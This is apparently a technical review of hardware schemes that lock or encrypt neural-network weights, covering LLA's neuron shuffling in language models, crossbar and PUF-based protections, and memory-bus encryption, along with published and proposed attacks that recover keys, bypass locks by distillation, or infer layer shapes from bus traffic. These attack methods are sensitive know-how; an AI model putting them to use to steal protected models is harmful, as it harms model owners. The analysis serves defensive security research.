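- (20 − 4 − 2 + 0) / 2 = 7

No value stands out any more. LLA also multiplies each rotated value by 1 or −1, chosen at random when the owner locks the model. In this example, the values become 13, −9, 11 and −7.

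The owner applies the same rotation and signs to *W*₂. If the weights leading to one output feature are 5, 2, 0 and 1, the module should produce 20×5 + 4×2 + 2×0 + 0×1 = 108. The rotated weights are 4, −1, 3 and −2, and the sum is still 52 + 9 + 33 + 14 = 108. The owner then publishes these weights in a secret order, as −2, 4, −1, 3. The key makes the hardware put the rotated values in the matching order.

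| Key | Order of the values | Sum with weights −2, 4, −1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Right key | −7, 13, −9, 11 | 14 + 52 + 9 + 33 = **108** |
| Wrong key that leaves the order unchanged | 13, −9, 11, −7 | −26 − 36 − 11 − 21 = **−94** |
| Wrong key that swaps −7 and −9 | −9, 13, −7, 11 | 18 + 52 + 7 + 33 = **110** |

For the whole module, let *P* be a matrix that moves the chosen neurons to the front, *R* the rotation with its random signs, and *K* the secret shuffle. All three are orthogonal, so multiplying by the transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) undoes them. With the right key, the locked module computes

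*Y* = *f*(*XW*₁*P*) *R K* (*K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*W*₂)

*K* cancels with *K*ᵀ, and then *R* with *R*ᵀ. *P* only reorders the neurons, so applying it before or after the activation function gives the same result, and it cancels with *P*ᵀ. That leaves the original module, *f*(*XW*₁)*W*₂.

The owner precomputes *W*₁*P* and *K*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*P*ᵀ*W*₂ and publishes both. The accelerator must apply the rotation *R* as an extra step, so *R* is also public, which leaves *K* as the only secret.

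### The switches and the length of the key

LLA shuffles results as they leave the systolic array. By default, it groups the output lanes in sixteens and feeds each group into a Beneš network, a standard arrangement of small switches. Each switch either passes its two input values straight through or swaps them, depending on one key bit.

Results leave the array at slightly different times, so a control unit delays the earlier ones until the whole group can enter the switches together. During every other matrix multiplication, the switches keep the lanes in their original order.

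A Beneš network with *N* lanes, where *N* is a power of 2, can produce any ordering. It has 2 log₂*N* − 1 stages with *N*/2 switches in each. Four lanes need 3 × 2 = 6 switches, or 1.5 key bits per neuron. Sixteen lanes need 7 × 8 = 56 switches, or 3.5 bits per neuron, so locking 2,048 neurons takes a key of 7,168 bits.

That figure overstates the number of possibilities. Sixteen values have 16! orderings, or about 2.1 × 10¹³, which is equivalent to about 44 bits. The 56 switches have 2⁵⁶ settings, so on average about 3,400 settings produce each ordering. The 7,168-bit key is therefore equivalent to one of about 5,660 bits, which is still far too many to guess.

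Li and colleagues argue that this redundancy makes the key harder to find by gradual adjustment. But their best attack searches for the ordering directly and ignores the switches, so the redundancy doesn't hinder it.

Most of the extra arithmetic comes from the rotation. Rotating 2,048 values takes about 4.2 million multiply-accumulate operations per token if the array does it as an ordinary matrix multiplication. A model with 4 to 8 billion parameters needs roughly one such operation per parameter for each token, so the rotation adds between 0.05 and 0.1 percent. Li and colleagues likewise report an overhead of less than 0.1 percent for a 7,168-bit key. Locking 8,192 neurons this way would take 16 times as much extra arithmetic. These figures count operations and do not measure a chip's speed, area or power use.

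### Tests on four models

Li and colleagues locked four models from Nvidia's Minitron family. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Feed-forward module | Features per token | Neurons in the module | MMLU before locking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 4B | Standard | 3,072 | 9,216 | 54.6% |
| Minitron 8B | Standard | 4,096 | 16,384 | 60.9% |
| Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W | Gated | 3,072 | 9,216 | 58.2% |
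| Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | Gated | 4,096 | 11,520 | 65.2% |

The experiments comparing LLA with HPNN locked between 256 and 8,192 neurons and averaged the results over ten random keys. HPNN's sign flips only slightly reduced performance in most settings, whereas LLA made every model unusable in every setting. In a separate test on Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B, LLA did very little damage when it locked randomly chosen neurons or a different block, so its effect depends on the outliers.

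The team then tried to recover the keys. Their strongest attack replaces each group's shuffle with a 16-by-16 table of adjustable numbers, so that each value goes partly to every position. As in the attack on HPNN, training fits these numbers to the outputs of a working copy. The attacker then sets the largest entry in each column to 1 and the rest to 0. A genetic attack, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the most promising keys, did worse, as did attacks that used text but no working copy.

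Key fidelity here means the share of locked neurons that the attack returns to their correct positions. It never exceeded 86 percent with 256 locked neurons or 38 percent with 8,192. Random guessing would get about 6 percent.

Li and colleagues also tested sign flips on the same selected neurons, with the rotation in place. Wrong keys disabled the model just as reliably, but the attack recovered every key bit for Llama-3.1 Minitron 4B W in several settings. The shuffle therefore adds protection that the choice of neurons and the rotation don't provide.

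However, each attack run had at most two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, and Li and colleagues kept the best of three runs. Someone trying to steal a model that cost millions of dollars could run the attack for weeks on many more processors. The time limit was also the same for every key length, even though locking 8,192 neurons creates 32 times as many unknowns as locking 256. Some of the drop from 86 to 38 percent may have occurred because the attack ran out of time.

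An 86 percent result also leaves only about 36 of 256 neurons out of place. The attack on HPNN recovered complete keys partly because it checked its results and corrected the least certain bits. A similar correction step seems an obvious thing to try on LLA, but Li and colleagues don't report trying one.

Key fidelity can also make an attack look less successful than it is. In the four-neuron example, four of the 24 orderings match positive values with positive weights and negative values with negative weights. These four give sums between 106 and 110, close to the correct 108, while the other 20 give sums between −94 and 38. If a single outlier dominated a real group of 16 with equal numbers of positive and negative values, about one ordering in 12,870 would match all the signs, and finding one of these would be far easier than finding the exact key.

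Real groups should be less vulnerable than this, because many neurons contribute and their outputs change from token to token. Li and colleagues also measured how well the models worked after the attacks. Performance varied by model, but longer keys consistently gave better protection.

### Getting around the key

Li and colleagues give two reasons why the geometric part of the HPNN attack, which tests one neuron at a time, shouldn't work on LLA. The locked layer has more neurons than inputs, a condition under which that attack already struggled. The rotation also ties the key bits together, so an attacker can't solve for them in small groups. Both arguments are reasonable, but they address only one known method and don't rule out others.

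In their threat model, Li and colleagues also assume that nobody can run an unauthorised model on the chip, which rules out a simple attack. Someone who could replace *W*₂ with their own weights could make each output feature copy a single lane and, if they could see those features, read the ordering from them. The chip therefore has to check that the weights it loads are genuine, which LLA's locking circuit doesn't do.

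The values passing between blocks need protection too. An attacker has the published weights and can calculate the rotated values for any input, so each output feature of the locked module provides an equation like the ones in the table. A single token provides thousands of these equations, all with the same unknown ordering. If the chip writes these features to external memory unencrypted, a buyer who taps the memory bus could probably solve for the key quickly.

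Changing the key after a leak wouldn't help much either. If the owner republished the same model in a new order, anyone could compare the two copies and see how the orders differ. Someone with the old key could then work out the new one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could bypass the locked block through distillation, which means training a replacement to imitate the original. In Minitron 4B, the locked feed-forward module has about 57 million weights, roughly 1.4 percent of the model, and the attacker already has the rest.

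Feed-forward modules can be replaced. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replaced every feed-forward module in several language models with a network of a different design, after training each network to reproduce the original module's outputs. They wanted to make published models expensive to fine-tune, which is a different kind of locking. They could train on the original modules' outputs, whereas a thief attacking LLA would see only the working model's final answers. That makes the thief's job harder, but the thief has only one module to replace.

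A thief might be able to get around the lock with even less effort by deleting the locked neurons and adding a few constants in their place. Sun and colleagues found that the extreme values stay nearly the same whatever the input and act as fixed additions that the model needs. This attack would work best when the lock covers only a few hundred neurons, because the rest of the module would remain intact. Nobody appears to have tried it on LLA.

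### Attacks on related schemes

No attack on LLA seems to have been published, but researchers have broken similar schemes for scrambling weights. Those schemes run part of the model inside a trusted enclave, a protected area of a processor, and send the heavy multiplications to an ordinary graphics processor with the weights scrambled.

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on schemes that shuffle the columns of a weight matrix or multiply each one by a secret number. Companies often build a private model by fine-tuning a public one, and fine-tuning barely changes the direction of each column (the proportions between its numbers). The attack matched each disguised column to the public column closest in direction, with more than 98 percent accuracy.

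*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to schemes that also add certain kinds of noise to the weights, including the defence that Wang and colleagues had proposed against their own attack. The paper also introduced a stronger scheme that mixes columns, but tested it only against an attack designed for the older schemes.

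LLA also mixes neurons, so an attacker could not usefully compare its weights directly with a public model's. But because the rotation is public, the attacker could match the columns of *W*₁ to find how the owner reordered the neurons, apply the same reordering and rotation to the public model's *W*₂, and look for the closest match to each published row. Each row has only 16 possible positions within its group of 16.

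If this works as well as it did for Wang and colleagues, it would reveal most or all of the key without querying a working chip. LLA therefore looks like a poor choice for a model fine-tuned from a public one, and better suited to a model its owner trained privately from the start.

### Models without outliers

LLA also depends on outliers in the model. Li and colleagues say that it is less effective on very small models, which lack prominent outliers, and expect it to work better on larger ones.

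Size may not be the only factor, because developers have a reason to remove outliers during training. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a training method called OSP that produced a 1.4-billion-parameter model with no extreme outliers after training on a trillion tokens. If such methods spread, LLA would have far fewer outliers to exploit.

Large models still have outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) found them in Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B and in the newer Qwen3-Next, whose design reduces the need for one kind of outlier. The paper argues that outliers help keep the model's other values in a workable range. LLA's selection step already measures outliers, so an owner can check for them before locking a model.

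## Scrambling weights inside memory arrays

LLA shuffles numbers after they leave the systolic array, while the model's weights stay in separate memory. In-memory computing uses the same cells to store the weights and do the multiplying. Disguising the stored weights in any way therefore changes the results, which the chip must correct with little overhead.

### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

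Many in-memory designs use memristors, resistors whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them. Leon Chua proposed them in 1971 as a fourth basic circuit element (Lillis and colleagues). In resistive RAM (RRAM), a common type, a voltage pulse grows a thin conducting filament through an insulator, and a pulse of opposite polarity dissolves it. The filament stays in place without power, so the cell keeps its weight. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (Singh, Zahoor and colleagues, 2023) describes cells with a resistance of about 1,500 ohms with the filament and 60,000 to 100,000 ohms without it.

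A crossbar is a grid with one of these cells wherever a row wire crosses a column wire. Each cell multiplies by Ohm's law, since the current through it equals the row's voltage times the cell's conductance (the inverse of its resistance). The currents entering a column wire then add together, by Kirchhoff's current law.

Every column produces its sum at the same moment, so the crossbar multiplies a list of inputs by a whole matrix in one step.

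Take a layer with four inputs and four neurons, A to D, whose weights range from 0 to 3.

| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Column total** | **5** | **4** | **2** | **7** |

A conductance can't be negative, so designers often use two cells for each weight. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes this for binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. A weight of +1 is stored as a low-resistance cell above a high-resistance one, and −1 is the reverse. An input of +1 switches on the upper row and an input of −1 switches on the lower row, so a large current flows only when input and weight match.

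### Why ordinary encryption doesn't fit

If an owner encrypted these weights with a standard cipher, the crossbar would multiply the inputs by the encrypted values and produce meaningless results. The chip could instead read out the weights row by row, decrypt them at the edge of the array and multiply them in ordinary digital circuits. But then, as Huang and colleagues point out, it would no longer compute in memory and would lose the speed and energy savings that justified the design.

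The chip could also decrypt the weights and write them back into the cells before running the network. *Enabling Secure in-Memory Neural Network Computing by Sparse Fast Gradient Encryption* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2019) considers this for VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Writing an RRAM cell takes about 100 nanoseconds, so writing that many weights one after another would take 14 seconds. A chip can write many cells at once, but each write wears out the cell a little, and cells typically last between a million and ten billion writes.

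Writing the weights back also leaves them unprotected while the chip is working, so a thief who cuts the power at that point gets the whole model. Singh and colleagues' design has this drawback because it derives a key from random variation in the crossbar, decrypts the model with it, and then writes the true weights over the cells that produced the key. This protects the model on its way to the customer, but not once someone has unlocked the chip.

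### Shuffling rows and columns

Suppose the owner of the example layer stores its columns in the secret order C, A, D, B.

| Input | First column | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Column total** | **2** | **5** | **7** | **4** |

The totals are correct but in the wrong places. The chip uses the key to match each total to its neuron. If a neuron in the next layer has weights of 3, 0, −1 and 1 for A, B, C and D, its sum should be 15 + 0 − 2 + 7 = 20. A thief who takes the columns in the order they appear gets 6 + 0 − 7 + 4 = 3.

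All the weights remain readable, and only their order is secret. Four columns can be ordered in 24 ways, and 128 columns in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways.

Huang and colleagues shuffle rows instead, so the inputs have to arrive in the matching order. A second array, made of volatile memory (SRAM), reorders the inputs. Each of its columns holds a single 1, which selects one input. Each time the chip starts up and proves its identity, the owner's server sends it the order. In simulations, an eight-layer network classified CIFAR-10 photographs with about 92 percent accuracy, but using a random order in just one layer cut accuracy to below 20 percent.

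The shuffling array takes up 23 percent more area than the 128-by-128 weight array it serves. It uses 23 percent as much energy and takes less than 1 percent as long, so several weight arrays can share it. Even so, shuffling every layer would increase the chip's area by about half with two-bit weights. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling only the two most significant bits of each weight in one early layer.

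They also suggest adding rows of fake weights. The shuffling array always sends these rows an input of zero, so they add nothing to the totals, but a thief doesn't know which rows to ignore. The extra rows require a larger shuffling array.

In *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) reorder rows with less added circuitry by using a key to rearrange them in groups of three. This increases the transistor count by 2.34 percent. In circuit simulations of a 256-by-128 array, their protections increased delay by 5.5 percent and power by 9.8 percent, and reduced the column currents by 8.8 percent. The simulations used preset weights instead of a trained network, so they don't show how accurate a stolen model would be.

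A designer can also change the values in a column. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme that flips every bit of the weights in selected columns. One secret bit per column records whether that column is flipped. With two-bit weights, each flipped weight *w* becomes 3 − *w*. Column A in the example changes from 2, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 2, 3, 2, and its total from 5 to 7. To recover the original total, the chip adds up the inputs, which gives 4, multiplies by 3 and subtracts 7 to get 5.

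### Encrypting only the weights that matter most

Cai and colleagues change only a few weights that have an unusually large effect. They calculate how quickly the network's error would grow if each weight changed, pick the top 20 or 30 in each layer, and shift each one slightly in the direction that increases the error. The key lists where these weights are and which way each one moved. To run the network, the chip uses the key to shift them back.

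In simulations on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, changing 20 weights per layer reduced ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.38 to 0.14 percent. Changing 30 per layer reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 71.59 to 0.82 percent. The changed weights stayed within the normal range of values, so they didn't stand out.

The chip decrypts each layer just before using it and re-encrypts it afterwards, so a thief who interrupts it finds only one layer decrypted. This adds little delay because restoring the ten changed weights in ResNet-101's first layer takes about one microsecond in RRAM, and the chip can restore later layers while earlier ones are running.

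Wear is a bigger problem, because the same cells change twice for every image. In a camera that processes 30 images a second, a cell that lasts a million writes would fail in under five hours, and one that lasts ten billion would fail in just over five years. Cai and colleagues suggest using the method for tasks that run only occasionally, such as face recognition on a phone, or spreading the writes across the memory.

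A stolen model that classifies nothing correctly can still help an attacker. Cai and colleagues used the encrypted ResNet-101 to design slightly altered images to fool the original model. These images cut the original's accuracy from 77 to 60 percent. Images designed with the true weights cut it to 24 percent, so encryption made this attack much weaker but didn't stop it.

*SNNGX* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids the wear by never writing the true weights into the cells. It encrypts only the sign bits of selected weights in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. Gradients are unreliable in these networks, so it uses a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that Li and colleagues tried against LLA, to find a small set of bits whose encryption ruins the model.

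The crossbar multiplies first and decrypts the result. If *x* is an input bit and *e* is a stored bit that the owner has flipped, the correct product is

(*x* × *e*) XOR *x*

If *x* is 0, this gives 0. If *x* is 1, it gives the opposite of *e*, which is the true bit.

In simulations, flipping 17 bits reduced a gesture-recognition network's accuracy from 91.7 to 9.1 percent, about what guessing would achieve. The decryption circuits occupy 4.7 percent of the area and add no delay, but they limit the chip to a rather slow 25 MHz.

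Wong and colleagues also report that decryption uses between 59 and 6,780 times less energy than a conventional method. The conventional method encrypts random bits, needs hundreds of thousands of them in most cases to do the same damage, and rewrites them all. By the team's own figures, decrypting one bit in their circuit takes almost 15 times as much energy as rewriting a cell, so the saving comes entirely from choosing the bits well enough to need far fewer of them.

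### Giving a cell's levels a secret meaning

A memristor can store more than one bit. In Singh and colleagues' cells, a series of pulses dissolves the filament in steps, producing several resistances between the lowest and highest. Four resistance levels are enough to store a two-bit weight.

In *Cross-Layer Security Through Multi-Level Cell Memories*, Tobar, Nassar and Henkel use multi-level cells to store weights in a disguised form that only logic on the accelerator chip can decode. They describe the inference overhead as negligible. Their scheme is for external memory, which only has to store the weights.

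It would be hard to do the same in a crossbar, because the current through a cell depends on its conductance, not on the value the designer assigns to it. There are 24 ways to assign the values 0 to 3 to four conductance levels. The chip can correct a column's total with simple arithmetic only if the values are in normal order or in reverse, which is the bit-flipping method described above. Using one secret assignment for a whole model would also give little protection, since a thief could try all 24.

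### Tuning a model to one chip

Some schemes adapt the model to the physical quirks of a particular chip, so a copy works badly on other chips. These schemes store no key.

Huang and colleagues tie a network to one chip using the converters that turn column currents into numbers. Manufacturing gives each converter small errors, which differ from chip to chip. The owner runs training images through the finished chip and adjusts the weights until the network works well despite the errors, which takes one or two passes through 50,000 images. In simulations, the tuned network was about 91 percent accurate on its own chip and 40 to 70 percent accurate on others. The method adds no circuitry, but the owner has to tune every chip, and a thief with enough training data could retune the stolen weights for a different chip in the same way.

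*Older and Wiser* creates the quirks deliberately, in SRAM cells instead of memristors. Running a transistor at a high voltage ages it, which raises the voltage needed to switch it on. In the simulated 45 nm circuits, 15 days at 2.5 volts raised this switch-on voltage by about 2.3 volts. An aged cell still stores its bit correctly but contributes less to the column's total. If 15 aged cells in a column all hold a 1, the converter's reading can be off by 12.

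The owner ages a random set of cells, then adjusts the weights to do two things at once:

minimise (error on the aged chip) − *λ* × (error on a normal chip)

*λ* sets how much weight training gives to making the model fail for thieves. The secret is which cells are aged and by how much. On CIFAR-10, several kinds of network kept nearly their full accuracy on the simulated aged chips and got about 10 percent on normal ones, the same as guessing. The method needs no extra hardware and adds no delay or power use when the model runs, though somebody has to age the chips. Ten years of normal use reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

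The security argument is based on the number of possible patterns, which exceeds 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a million cells. It assumes that an attacker can't measure the cells. An attacker who could load their own weights into the chip might measure them by activating a few cells at a time and watching the totals, much like the attack on LLA that uses substituted weights.

### Recovering a PUF key one bit at a time

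A physical unclonable function (PUF) turns manufacturing variation into a key that the chip regenerates when needed, so there is no stored key to steal. In earlier work, Rajendran and colleagues used a PUF to protect binary networks in RRAM. One of their methods divides a layer's 512 columns into 256 neighbouring pairs and swaps the two columns in a pair if its key bit is 1. The cells hold the swapped columns, and the chip uses the key to undo the swaps.

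The extra circuits are selectors and XOR gates, which add less than 1 percent to power consumption. Without the key, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 96.04 to 52.96 percent.

Basak, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network*, recovered most of the key without accessing the PUF. The attack assumes that the attacker has read the stored weights out of the crossbar, knows the network's design and has 5,000 labelled digits. It runs entirely on the attacker's own computer.

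1. Start by assuming that all 256 key bits are 0.
2. Measure the network's accuracy with the first bit set to 0, then with it set to 1.
3. Keep whichever value gives the higher accuracy.
4. Do the same for each of the other bits.

This takes 512 accuracy measurements, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for trying every key. A variant of the attack guesses a block of several bits at a time and keeps the best combination. The results are averages over 100 random keys, or over ten keys for eight-bit blocks.

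| Bits guessed together | Key fidelity | Accuracy after attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.14% | 93.47% | 7 minutes |
| 4 | 85.63% | 93.63% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 86.99% | 93.92% | 59 minutes |

The simplest attack got 39 of the 256 bits wrong, but the network it recovered still came within three percentage points of the original's 96.45 percent accuracy. The wrong bits probably belong mostly to pairs whose order makes little difference, which is also why the attack couldn't determine them.

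The keys were random numbers generated in software, and all three protected layers shared one key. Rajendran and colleagues' estimate of 2⁷⁶⁸ possible keys assumes a separate key for each layer. With separate keys, an attacker would have to guess three times as many bits, and each guess would change only one layer, so its effect on accuracy would be harder to see. The attack would probably take longer and recover somewhat less.

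Basak and colleagues also trained a binary network from scratch on the same 5,000 digits and got only 59 percent accuracy. This comparison overstates the value of the stolen weights, because an ordinary network trained on that many digits usually gets well over 90 percent. The attack shows that the lock is weak, but a thief would gain little by stealing this particular model.

### Why a partly right key gives itself away

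To see what the attack relies on, suppose the owner in the four-column example has swapped both pairs, so the stored order is B, A, D, C. The next neuron's sum should again be 20.

| Pairs the thief swaps back | Totals, in order | Next neuron's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4, 5, 7, 2 | 7 |
| First | 5, 4, 7, 2 | 10 |
| Second | 4, 5, 2, 7 | 17 |
| Both | 5, 4, 2, 7 | 20 |

Correcting the first pair adds 3 and correcting the second adds 10, whether or not the other pair is right. Each correct guess brings the sum closer to 20, so the thief can work out the bits one at a time. The effects are less regular in a real network, but a correct bit usually raises accuracy slightly over thousands of images.

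A good cipher prevents this by making every part of the output depend on every bit of the key. With AES, changing one key bit changes about half of the decrypted bits. A key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces the same kind of noise as a random key, so the thief can't tell the guess was close.

Most of the other schemes also have keys that a thief could correct piece by piece.

| Scheme | One piece of the secret | Does a partly right secret help? |
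|---|---|---|
| Row shuffling (Huang and colleagues) | The position of one input | Yes. With half the positions right, accuracy was too high to count as protected |
| Groups of three rows (Rahman and Burleson) | The order within one group | Probably, but they didn't test accuracy |
| A few changed weights (Cai and colleagues) | The place and direction of one change | Probably. Accuracy fell gradually as they changed more weights |
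| Flipped sign bits (Wong and colleagues) | The place of one flipped bit | Yes. In the worst case, finding 5 of 17 restored about 40 percent accuracy |
| Aged cells (*Older and Wiser*) | Whether one cell is aged | Probably, though a single cell would have very little effect |

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-right order is a problem but argue that a thief is unlikely to find one. Their formula for the chance of guessing at least *n* positions correctly simplifies to at most 1/*n*!, which for 64 positions is about one in 10⁸⁹. That bound applies to a single random guess, but a thief could start with any order, swap two rows, and keep the swap if accuracy rises. With 128 rows, there are only 8,128 possible swaps at each step.

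Rahman and Burleson's figure of 2¹⁰⁹ possible keys has a similar weakness. It matches 42 separate groups of three rows, since each group has six possible orders and 6⁴² is about 2¹⁰⁹. If a thief can test the groups separately, one pass through all of them takes 252 tries.

The schemes that change only a few weights are harder to attack this way, because the thief first has to find those weights. Cai and colleagues recalculated the gradients on encrypted models to see whether they would reveal the changed weights. The 1,000 most sensitive weights in each layer included 14 percent of the changed ones in ResNet-101 and 41 percent in VGG-16. Wong and colleagues found that no single bit had much effect, so a thief might see little improvement until several guesses were right. They recommend encrypting at least 30 weights in any layer. Neither team tested whether a thief could repair the model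 by training it further on a small dataset, which might work well when so few weights are wrong.

In their October 2025 paper, Rajendran and colleagues strengthened the PUF scheme by combining swaps with sign changes. If a key bit is 1, the owner reverses the sign of every weight in a column, changes its threshold *B* to 2 − *B*, and has the chip reverse the output. Suppose a column's total is 4 and its threshold is 2, so the neuron outputs +1. The stored version has a total of −4 and a threshold of 0, so it outputs −1, which the chip reverses to +1. Adding 2 to the threshold keeps the output correct when the original total equals the original threshold.

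Without the key, accuracy in their tests was between 7.7 and 13.3 percent, about the same as guessing. Accuracy this low should make the bit-by-bit attack harder to start, because correcting one sign may not raise it while hundreds of others are wrong. But a thief could track how much probability the network gives to the right answers, which can rise before accuracy does. Reversing a column's sign is also essentially the HPNN lock, which Li and colleagues broke using a working chip. Basak and colleagues left sign changes for future work, and Rajendran and colleagues didn't test any attack that tries to recover the key.

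Rajendran and colleagues suggest using a cryptographic function to stretch a short PUF response into a longer key. This wouldn't stop the attack, because the thief guesses the individual swaps and never needs the PUF response that produced them.

### Results from fabricated chips

The accuracy figures so far all come from software, and the area, delay and power figures mostly come from circuit simulations. Relying on software matters less than usual for Basak and colleagues' attack, since a real thief would also run it in software. They left out the step of physically reading the weights, which they assume the attacker can do without errors.

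Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested encryption on real 28 nm devices in *Embedding security into ferroelectric FET array via in situ memory operation*. Their memory uses ferroelectric transistors, which can hold a high or low switching voltage without power. Each encrypted bit is stored in two transistors, one set high and the other low. The key bit determines which of the two receives the read voltage, so reading the cell combines the stored bit with the key.

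The researchers built an array of 56 transistors that holds 28 encrypted bits. The correct key recovered all the bits, a key of all zeros recovered 50 percent, and a random key recovered 32.1 percent, or 9 of 28. The researchers treat the lower figure as better protection, but a thief should expect to get about half the bits right by chance, and flipping every bit of the 9-of-28 result would give 19 right.

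In an evaluation of a larger, 128-by-128 array, the method decrypted about 14 times as much data per second as an AES circuit, with a negligible increase in power. But one key bit can cover a whole block of cells, leaving a thief only two possibilities to try for each block. Giving every cell its own random bit would be far more secure, but the key would be as large as the encrypted data, and the chip would have to store it securely.

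*Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network built on commercial flash memory. A weak erase operation leaves the cells of one layer with random conductances that differ from chip to chip, and the network learns to work with that layer. A thief who copied the trained weights to another chip would find a different random layer there. The team reports high accuracy with a training method that only passes data forwards, which suits the wiring of flash memory. As with tuning for converter errors, the owner has to do some training for every chip sold, which would be much harder for a large language model than for a small sensor.

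## Hiding weights and layer shapes on the memory bus

In-memory designs compute where the weights are stored, but most accelerators move the weights over the memory bus, where a thief can intercept them. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the thief can't get inside the accelerator or the DRAM and can only record what passes between them.

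### What a tap shows

If the weights are unencrypted, a recording of the memory bus traffic contains the whole model. A thief only has to work out which numbers belong to which layer, and the order in which the chip fetches them makes this fairly easy.

On some devices the thief doesn't need a probe. In phones and many embedded computers, the processor and the accelerator share the same DRAM. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, loaded three small networks on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer of this kind, and copied every weight out of the shared memory. This took administrator rights but no software exploit.

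Encryption hides the values but not the addresses, because the DRAM has to know which location to read or write. The addresses give away a lot:

- Addresses that the chip reads but never writes hold weights.
- Addresses that it writes and later reads hold one layer's outputs, which are the next layer's inputs. When the chip starts reading what it has just written, a new layer has probably begun.
- The amount of data in each group depends on the layer's dimensions.
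- Repeating patterns reveal how the chip divides a large layer into blocks, called tiles. Shrivastava and Sarangi (2023), in *SparseLock*, applied a Fourier transform, which picks out regular rhythms, to the sequence of tiles in the first layer of the image classifier VGG-16. It showed three peaks, one for each of the three nested loops that the chip was running.

### Working out a layer from its traffic

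A convolutional layer takes in a stack of square grids, called channels, and produces another stack. It has a small square filter of weights for each pair of input and output channels. If the grids are *W* values wide, there are *C* channels, and the filters are *k* values wide, the layer has

inputs = *W*ᵢₙ² × *C*ᵢₙ

weights = *k*² × *C*ᵢₙ × *C*ₒᵤₜ

outputs = *W*ₒᵤₜ² × *C*ₒᵤₜ

If each value takes one byte and crosses the bus once, the tap records 65,536 bytes of inputs, 73,728 bytes of weights and 131,072 bytes of outputs.

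The input and output totals are powers of two, so all the widths and channel counts must be too. The weight total is 9 × 8,192, and the 9 can only come from *k*². Filters nearly always have an odd width, so these are 3 by 3, and the two channel counts multiply to 8,192. Choosing an input width then fixes everything else.

| Input width | Input channels | Output channels | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
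| 16 | 256 | 32 | 64 |
| **32** | **64** | **128** | **32** |
| 64 | 16 | 512 | 16 |

Four other combinations fit the totals, but they are even more lopsided. Convolutional layers usually keep the width of their input or halve it, so the attacker can choose the middle row without decrypting anything.

In real traffic, a chip may fetch the same data several times, which can leave several candidate shapes for each layer. The attacker can still discard any shape whose outputs don't fit the next layer's inputs.

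Some accelerators compress data by leaving out zeros, so the amount of traffic depends on the values as well as the layer's size. An attack called HuffDuff gets around this by choosing the inputs. Suppose a row of pixels is all zeros except for one. With a filter five values wide, the non-zero pixel produces three non-zero outputs if it is at the edge of the row, four if it is one place further in, and five if it is nearer the middle. A filter three values wide would give two at the edge and three further in. The volume of compressed data reveals these counts, and therefore the filter's width, even if the chip encrypts the data. Shrivastava and Sarangi report that HuffDuff cuts the possible architectures for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to between 40 and 70.

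Leaving out zeros when writing to memory can also expose the weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack that recovers the layer structure and then the weights of a network whose data is fully encrypted in memory. The chip writes less data when a ReLU neuron switches off, and the point where this happens depends on the weights. An attacker can vary the input to look for that point, much as the attack on HPNN looks for bends in the output.

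An attacker on a shared server may not be able to reach the bus. For networks running on an ordinary processor, Liu developed GANRED, which measures how heavily the victim's network uses one small part of the shared cache. The attacker builds a copy one layer at a time, tries every plausible shape for the next layer, and keeps the one whose cache activity matches the victim's for longest. GANRED found the exact structure of every network in Liu's tests. Like the attack on the PUF key in the previous section, it works because the attacker can confirm a correct guess about one part before getting the rest right.

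### Encryption that keeps up with the bus

Encrypting everything on the bus is simple in principle but can slow an accelerator, which moves data faster than typical encryption engines can process it. Zuo and colleagues report that a typical hardware AES engine handles about 8 gigabytes per second, while a graphics processor's memory bus carries more than 160. Their simulated processor had six engines, one for each memory controller, with a combined rate of 48 gigabytes per second. Encryption reduced the number of instructions the processor completed per cycle by 45 to 54 percent during matrix multiplication.

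The usual way to hide the delay is counter mode:

pad = AES(key, address, counter)

encrypted data = data XOR pad

The chip can compute the pad while it waits for the data, so only the quick XOR remains when the data arrives. The counter goes up with every write, so no pad is used twice. This method reduces the performance of ordinary processors by about 5 percent. On the simulated graphics processor, it was no better than encrypting the data directly, because fetching the counters added traffic to a bus that was already the bottleneck. Only a counter cache twice the size of the processor's main on-chip cache gave an improvement.

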